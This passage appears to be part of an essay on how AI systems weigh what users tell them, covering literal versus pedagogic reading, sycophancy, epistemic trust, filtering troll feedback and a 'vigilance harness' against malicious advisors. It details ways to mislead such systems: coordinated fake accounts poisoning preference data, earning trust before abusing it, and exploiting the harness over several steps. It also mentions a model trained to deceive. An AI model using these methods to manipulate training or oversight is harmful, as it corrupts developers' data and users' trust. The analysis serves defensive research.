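Developers use "literal" in another sense. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, the company trained that model to follow instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred people's intentions more freely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, describes a model that doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another or infer requests that nobody made. In both guides, literalness limits what the model does in response to an instruction, not what it believes. Taking a statement at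 face value normally means believing it, so if a user invents a train strike, an assistant can follow the request for a route exactly and still plan a journey by bus.

Claude Opus 4.8 follows instructions literally, but it was also one of the models that did worse with Robinson and colleagues' malicious advisor.

### What literal reading costs

Anthropic recommends literal behaviour for tasks that need precision and predictable results, such as extracting data in a fixed format. It also warns that if a developer asks Claude Opus 4.8 to review code and "be conservative", the model may find as many bugs as earlier models did but report fewer, because it follows the request more strictly and leaves out bugs it considers minor. This behaviour would also help someone who wanted the bugs to go unreported.

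Everyday requests often depend on implied meaning. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted it to make the changes. The guide offers developers one standing instruction for the model to infer the most likely useful action and carry it out, and another for it to change nothing without a clear request. *PragReST* (2026) trained a model on examples the model generated itself, which shifted its preference from the literal reading of a remark to the intended one.

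The cost can be hard to detect, however. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested a team of four language models. Three "directors" each saw one side of a target structure and told a "builder" which blocks to place. The researchers told some builders to take every message at face value, and told others to think about how well each message met Grice's maxims. In 40 games under each condition, the builders could also preview where each instruction would lead. On average, they raised the completed share of the structure by this many percentage points:

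| Instruction to the builder | GPT-4.1-mini directors | GPT-5.4-mini directors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Take messages at face value | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Consider Grice's maxims | 8.7 | 8.4 |

Reading at face value made no statistically significant difference. The only improvement near the usual threshold for significance was the rise from 5.8 to 8.7, but the researchers made eight such comparisons, so one result like that could easily be chance. Without the preview, considering the maxims didn't help at all. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer directors already wrote messages clear enough for a literal builder. That would fit Milli and Dragan's advice to make systems easier to teach, but it depends on capable and willing speakers.

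All the directors in this experiment wanted the structure finished, but they sometimes described it inaccurately, which led to more failed moves. A stronger builder could turn more of these descriptions into legal moves, but those moves were no more likely to be right. Better interpretation can recover what a speaker meant by a muddled message, but not a fact that the speaker got wrong or withheld.

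Literal reading also slows learning from honest people. An honest teacher needs the same seven pavement walks as a manipulator to show a literal reader that grass really is forbidden, while a pedagogic reader would need only one. The slowdown may be much smaller with real teachers, who don't follow the designer's formula, as Milli and Dragan's test suggested.

### Resisting lies and accepting corrections

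A system that gives less weight to everything people tell it will resist both lies and corrections. Suppose users contradict a model 100 times and are right 70 times. If the model never changes its answer, it avoids 30 new mistakes but keeps 70 old ones.

Training can produce this kind of stubbornness. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, or to do each when appropriate. Training only for resistance helped the models keep right answers but left them unable to give up wrong ones. Training only for acceptance generally did the reverse. The balanced training gave the best overall accuracy.

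Even without such training, more capable models may also become harder to correct. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.74% of valid corrections on a set of difficult exam questions, while the much stronger GPT-4o accepted 85.32%. The paper suggests that larger models rely more on their existing knowledge, which is often sensible but doesn't help when the user knows better.

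Later work found the same trade-off in newer models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measured how often models gave in to users and how often they revised an answer when given good information. The two rates rose together, with a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models. The comparison included models that researchers had tried to make less deferential, either by instructing them or by altering their internal activity. A low sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model has become less responsive to what users tell it, without any improvement in its judgment.

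Simply telling a model not to be swayed is unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) tested six models on questions whose wording presupposed an opinion. An instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with them more. A prompt that led the models to reason about how things would stand under different circumstances removed nearly all the effect of the wording in most cases.

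Some evidence suggests that models can avoid part of the trade-off by thinking before they answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that challenges containing no new information could prompt a model to correct its own mistakes if it had room to reason. The length of reply the model could write affected how much a method for suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction. Such a challenge helps only by making the model check its work, so the benefit is limited by how well the model can recognise its own errors.

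To see whether a defence improves a model's judgement, researchers have to test on the same questions whether the model accepts true corrections and rejects false ones. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that does this by presenting each question in six ways: alone, with a user pressing for the right answer, with a user pressing for a wrong one, with information that supports the model's original answer, with information that conflicts with it, and with conflicting information alongside a user's false claim. A model that treats all contradiction alike can't do well on all six. Distinguishing literal from pedagogic reading doesn't solve this problem, because a true correction and a false one can use the same words.

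### Literal reading as one layer of defence

The best argument for literal interpretation is that it makes it harder to mislead a system by saying or doing nothing. A manipulator who avoids grass they are allowed to walk on has done nothing objectionable and made no false statement that could be checked. Some people may have no other way to mislead the system, because others would notice if they walked on forbidden grass.

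The size of this benefit in the park is considerable. Suppose the robot's penalty is again the square of the probability it gives to the wrong answer, and grass is allowed half the time. With the 1% slip rate, the average penalties after one walk are:

| What the manipulator does | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps to the pavement | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Takes the grass only when it is forbidden | 0.70 | 0.98 |

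A robot that ignored people and stayed at even odds would score 0.25. So a literal reader does almost as well as that robot against someone who can only hide the truth, and it can still learn from honest people. Against someone who can also send overt false signals, it does nearly three times as badly as the robot that ignores people.

An office assistant might announce a payment and go ahead unless somebody objects. If it assumes its users are cooperative teachers, it would take silence from the finance team as approval, because a helpful colleague who saw a problem would have mentioned it. A dishonest colleague could then let a bad payment through by saying nothing. A more literal assistant would wait for explicit approval, which would also leave a record of who gave it.

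Asking for confirmation is a related precaution. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that when a user's intention is unclear, the model may propose a step and wait. For longer tasks, the guide suggests telling the model to carry on under reasonable assumptions but stop before anything irreversible or destructive. Confirmation does little against a manipulator who answers the question, but it could work well when the question goes to someone else, such as an account holder whose assistant has just received a hidden instruction to trust a company.

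Literal reading also makes limits on individual influence more useful. Suppose the robot in the park counted only one walk per person. A manipulator who wanted it to be 99% sure that grass was forbidden would need six accomplices if the robot read the walks literally, and none if it read them pedagogically. The robot would need to tell people apart, and the limit wouldn't help against someone who walked on the grass to mislead it, because one person is enough for that.

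## Can a system learn whom to trust?

A designer who builds a literal or a pedagogic reader decides in advance why people behave as they do. The designer could instead treat each person's motive as unknown and have the system infer both the motive and the goal from the person's behaviour.

People seem to do something like this. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people could not rely on communication as heavily as they do without some protection against mistakes and lies. They proposed that listeners check a message's source for competence and goodwill, and its content against what they already believe.

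*Epistemic trust* (2012), by Patrick Shafto, Baxter Eaves and colleagues, describes a Bayesian model of a learner who is unsure about the world, how much an informant knows and whether the informant means to help. Each statement the learner hears updates all of these beliefs together. The model reproduced several findings about young children, such as their greater trust in people who have been right before. It explained the differences between three- and four-year-olds by a change in how helpful they expect people to be.

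### Motive in the park

Suppose the robot in the park example doesn't know the user's motive. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the user is a helpful teacher, who takes the grass whenever it is allowed, and a 20% chance that the user is a manipulator, who always keeps to the pavement. As before, the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and assumes that people make a mistake on 1% of walks.

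The user walks on the pavement. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of user do this 99% of the time. If grass is allowed, the probability is

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206

so the chance that grass is allowed falls to 0.206 / (0.206 + 0.99), or 17%. That lies between the pedagogic reader's 1% and the literal reader's 34%.

Now the same user takes the pavement four more times. If the robot treats motive as a fixed trait of the user, its estimate stays at about 17%. A helpful teacher would almost never avoid permitted grass five times in a row, but a manipulator would, and a manipulator's fifth walk is no more informative than the first. If m is the initial chance that the user is a manipulator, no number of pavement walks by that user can push the estimate below

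m / (1 + m)

which is one sixth here. But if the robot judges the motive afresh for each walk, every walk cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were, and five walks leave a 0.04% chance that grass is allowed. So remembering who did what protects the robot against repetition.

This protection has three weaknesses, which also affect more practical systems. One is that a person can open several accounts. If the robot mistakes one person's five accounts for five unrelated people, it repeats the calculation in which it judged motives afresh each time, and ends up at 0.04%.

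A manipulator can also earn trust before abusing it. Suppose this one first crosses a lawn that the robot already knows is open. The robot expects that from 99% of helpful teachers and 1% of manipulators, so its odds that the person is helpful rise from 4:1 to 396:1. When the person then keeps off a new lawn, the robot's estimate of the chance that grass is allowed there falls to 1.2%, nearly as low as under the pedagogic reading.

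Some honest people also behave unusually. Someone who dislikes wet shoes may keep to the pavement beside a lawn that the robot knows is open. The robot assigns a 96% chance that this person is a manipulator, because it has no other explanation for avoiding the lawn. A designer could add this explanation to its model, but a manipulator could then pass for someone who dislikes wet shoes.

### When the listener knows the motive

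A listener who knows exactly what a speaker wants may still be unable to learn much from them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such a listener can learn. In their model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't and can say anything without penalty, the listener can't check the message, and both know how far their interests differ.

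Here is their best-known example, with invented numbers. A seller knows that a bicycle is worth somewhere between £0 and £100, with every value equally likely, and wants the buyer to guess £10 too high. The buyer can't believe exact figures, because the seller would add £10 to them. The seller and buyer can use at most two messages, "low" for bicycles worth less than £30 and "high" for the rest. The buyer then guesses £15 or £65, the middle of each range. A seller whose bicycle is worth exactly £30 would like a guess of £40, which is £25 away from both. Sellers of cheaper bicycles prefer the guess of £15 and sellers of more expensive ones prefer £65, so none of them gains by sending the wrong message.

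If the seller wanted the guess to be only £1 too high, up to seven different messages could work. At £25 or more, no message tells the buyer anything. In general, if b is the size of the bias as a share of the whole range, the number of useful messages is the largest whole number N for which

2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

Better reasoning by the listener can't raise this number. To learn more from people whose interests differ from its own, a system has to check some of what they tell it or penalize lying.

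### Helpers and trolls

One way to check a user's feedback is to compare it with everybody else's. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half were "trolls", who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

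The filter works by training on part of the data and predicting the labels in the rest. An example looks doubtful if the user's label differs from the prediction, and a user looks doubtful if this happens too often. The final classifiers made errors at these rates:

| What the researchers removed | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Doubtful examples | 19% | 31% |
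| Doubtful users | 23% | 38% |
| Doubtful users, then doubtful examples | 12% | 28% |
| Trolls' data, using the true answers | 8% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, information about users was clearly useful. One wrong label could be a slip, but eight wrong labels out of ten probably aren't. Removing whole users alone did worse than removing single examples because, as Ju and colleagues explain, it also throws away the correct labels that trolls supply. The best method removed the worst users and then checked the remaining examples. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

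The gaslight trolls submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and always labelled them safe. No method did better against them than leaving the data alone. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind. The filter learns from the same data as the classifier, so it has little chance of detecting false labels that no other labels contradict. False votes about an invented animal are hard to detect for the same reason.

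Removing doubtful users caught 63% of the gaslight trolls' examples and none of the helpers', yet the classifier performed worse than with no filter. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. Each training set had only about 200 messages from about 20 users, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

They also tested a method based on users' records, using 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in August 2022. The method identified poor messages better when it considered the sender's other messages. But the test concerned what people wrote to the chatbot, not whether their ratings were honest.

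In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) announced that Meta would filter the chatbot's future training data by user. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They trained reward models on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from the public. Removing users whose ratings too often disagreed with the model's predictions raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 ratings from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings raised this to 89.2%. Paid workers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which favoured the models trained on their ratings.

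The gain from filtering may have been small because few people gave false ratings. A classifier marked about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic, but Xu and colleagues found that much of their feedback still seemed genuine. In these people's conversations, paid workers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users had liked and 76.6% of those they had not rated. In ordinary conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes from abusive users therefore still carried some information, which the system would have lost by filtering those users out.

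This kind of filter can miss a patient attacker. Someone who rates honestly nearly all the time stays below the removal threshold, and the check on single examples catches their occasional lies only if other people's data cover the same subject.

### Rating the raters

Standard preference training assumes that all annotators choose the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists several studies that give each annotator a separate β, so that a reliable person's votes count for more. Someone still has to estimate each β, usually without knowing the right answers.

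Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, learn which annotators to trust by repeating two steps until the numbers settle. They estimate which answer is better from the votes and each annotator's record, then use those estimates to update the records. Training gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree, so a five-to-none vote counts for more than a three-to-two vote. Under their formula, even an evenly split comparison keeps at least half of the maximum weight. Models trained this way did better than those trained with standard methods.

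The records show what kinds of mistakes a person makes, so a consistent liar's votes are useful. Suppose only 20% of an annotator's past votes went to the answer that the method rates as better. When this person votes for B, the formula counts the vote as evidence for A and multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

The method would treat an honest person with unusual taste like a liar. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has one true preference, though they describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. If most annotators like long answers, someone who sincerely prefers short ones has the same record as a liar, and the method counts their vote for a short answer as evidence for the long one. People with many accounts could also exploit the method. If 30 coordinated accounts outnumber 20 honest annotators, the method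 could treat the accounts' preferences as the true ones and rate the honest annotators as unreliable.

Judging annotators by their own consistency avoids comparing them with the majority, but it still affects whose views count. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many ratings don't express a real opinion, so the filtered verdicts may be better. But the removed ratings leaned in a particular direction, so a developer who filters them out can't expect the errors to cancel.

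### Testing users without their noticing

A chatbot company can't easily give its users test questions, because they choose their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way around this for chatbots that sometimes show two answers and ask which is better. The company would take the two answers from different models, one known to be stronger. The probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer is then

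½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If μ is 0.74, an attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons and a random clicker in about 25.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. They kept the votes of the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on them. In the main tests, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering did not change the win rate when both answers came from the same model.

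The method measures carelessness, but it would also remove someone who always votes for the worse answer, because that person would appear completely inattentive. It would probably miss someone who lies about a single subject. If μ is 0.98 and a user answers 45 comparisons honestly and 5 dishonestly, the user still picks the stronger model about 44 times out of 50, far more often than a random clicker. Cai and Li assume that each user's attentiveness stays constant, and suggest that later versions let it vary with the prompt.

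An honest user with unusual needs could fail the test. The formula gives 60% both for a fully attentive user whose questions favour the stronger model only slightly (μ = 0.6, η = 1) and for an inattentive user whose questions always favour it (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li therefore need outside information about μ, such as expert ratings, and suggest grouping users by what they ask about. Someone who likes the weaker model's style would still look careless.

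### Choosing whom to ask

A system could choose whom to ask for feedback, instead of sorting through feedback that has already arrived, as the methods above do. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary service that recommends conference papers to a student. Each day it can either recommend a conference or ask one of three professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one is barely better than random (β = 0.01) and one is almost always right (β = 50). The service plans ahead, so it asks only when the answer is likely to improve later recommendations enough to justify a day without a recommendation.

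Across 20 such problems, this method earned more than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It also learned the relevance of each kind of paper more accurately. When the service could decide when to ask but had to ask a randomly chosen professor, it typically failed to find the best conference.

The most reliable teacher isn't always the best one to ask. A near-perfect professor picks the better of two papers almost every time, so their choices don't show how much better it is. A noisier professor makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large, so a system can estimate its size from how often they pick each paper.

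To estimate how reliable a teacher is, Freedman and colleagues use how often the teacher prefers the worse of two items:

β × (difference in value) = ln(1 / P − 1)

where P is the share of times the teacher picks the worse item. Someone who does so more than half the time would get a negative β, which would be a sign of lying or of different tastes. But their framework has no such teachers. All of them share the same values, and the worst answer at random.

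Letting the system choose whom to ask could still help against manipulators, because they could no longer decide how often to vote. Opening more accounts would help them only if the system picked those accounts. A manipulator with a good record would be particularly dangerous, since the system would keep asking them. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of reliability could reflect seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system using these estimates might rarely consult some groups.

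### Keeping score of an advisor

Robinson and colleagues built motive inference into an AI agent, as a response to the damage that malicious advice did in their experiments. They call it a vigilance harness. It asks the model three questions in separate contexts, so that the advisor's arguments can't influence the model's own judgement:

1. What action does the advisor recommend?
2. How good is that action, on a scale from −1 to 1? The model answers this without seeing the advisor's message.
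3. What would the model do without any advice?

The harness then updates λ, its estimate of how useful the advisor is, which starts at one half. It treats a rating of v as evidence with probability (1 + v) / 2 if the advisor is helpful and (1 − v) / 2 if the advisor is malicious. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate, and the harness moves λ part of the way towards it:

new λ = λ + ½ × |v| × (Bayesian estimate − λ)

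When the advisor and the model disagree, the harness follows whichever has the higher score. The advisor's score is λ, and the model's is τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

The harness raised the average success rate from 31% to 67% when advice was malicious, but lowered it from 91% to 74% when advice was helpful. Models working alone succeeded 71% of the time, so the harness reduced the benefit of a good advisor from about 20 points to 3. It worked mostly by making models ignore both kinds of advisor. These figures don't support Robinson and colleagues' claim that the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice.

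The arithmetic suggests why. In the shopping and coding tasks, the model makes only one decision. If λ starts at one half for each problem, a single rating can move it no lower than 0.25 and no higher than 0.75. With τ at 0.7, the harness follows an advisor it disagrees with only if the recommended action scores above about 0.89. With τ below 0.25 it always follows the advisor, and with τ above 0.75 it never does. The success rates fit this closely:

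| Setting of τ | Coding, malicious | Coding, helpful | Shopping, malicious | Shopping, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 41% | 98% | 22% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 100% | 58% | 93% |
| Model's estimated ability | 63% | 83% | 67% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 68% | 67% | 70% |

In these two tasks, setting τ to 0.5 would have kept all the benefit of good advice and prevented much of the harm. Robinson and colleagues recommend setting τ to the model's estimated ability, which gave a better balance over all three tasks. On the web task, where models rated even good actions poorly, a τ of 0.5 cut success with a helpful advisor from 83% to 33%. With so few problems, it is hard to know which setting would work best elsewhere.

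Whether the harness is worth using depends on what share of advisors are malicious. With the recommended setting, and counting every failure equally, following advice without the harness gives a higher average success rate if fewer than about 32% of advisors are malicious. If more than about 39% are, the model does better working alone. The harness is the best option only between those two thresholds. It would be useful more often if following a malicious advisor did more harm than an ordinary failure, as it does when the result is a virus or a scam.

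An advisor could also exploit the harness over several steps. Two pieces of advice with top ratings raise λ to 0.875. If the next recommendation scores −0.5, λ falls only to 0.83, so a harness with τ at 0.7 still follows it, even though the model rated the action harmful. An advisor whose λ has fallen could return under a new name and start again at one half. Because the ratings come from the model itself, a good suggestion may get a low rating when an honest advisor has information the model lacks, which is when advice could help most.

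The harness's results also depend on accurate ratings. In the box-pushing puzzles, models judged bad moves less accurately, and warning them about the advisor worked better than the harness. The harness also used more text per action, so it would cost more to run.

### Doing without a judgement of motive

A developer can protect a system without deciding who is honest. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that allow for a limited number of flipped votes, whether they come from one liar or fifty accounts, but the developer has to guess the limit.

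Another option is to use rewards to encourage honesty. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction, which rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. If an observer assigns a 50% probability to the answer another person gave, and raises it to 80% after seeing yours, you earn log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47 points. Nobody needs to know the right answer. Under the method's assumptions, honesty is each participant's best strategy when everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues also proved that this holds approximately when participants have different background beliefs, provided there are enough participants.

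The method was tested on language models, not on users. An 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to deceive regained most of its lost truthfulness when trained with these rewards, even when the observer was a model about sixty times smaller. The method would be harder to apply to public ratings, because a vandal may not care about points and the guarantee doesn't cover someone who runs fifty accounts that all predict each other's answers. It covers only a single person deciding whether to lie.

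The simplest protection is to limit how much any one user can change. The pessimistic median does this by giving each labeler one position on each feature, however extreme. A company could also cap the number of votes it counts from each account on a subject. This would limit even someone who has spent months earning trust, because a good record earns no extra votes. It also treats people with unusual tastes like everyone else. However, an expert who reports a hundred real errors in a model's chemistry counts for no more than someone who reports five.

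Like the median, a cap fails against someone with enough accounts. Hillel and colleagues' attack used 200 false votes. If a company counted at most five votes from each account on a subject, one person would need 40 accounts to cast them. That might stop a casual attacker, but probably not a business that expects to profit from the result.
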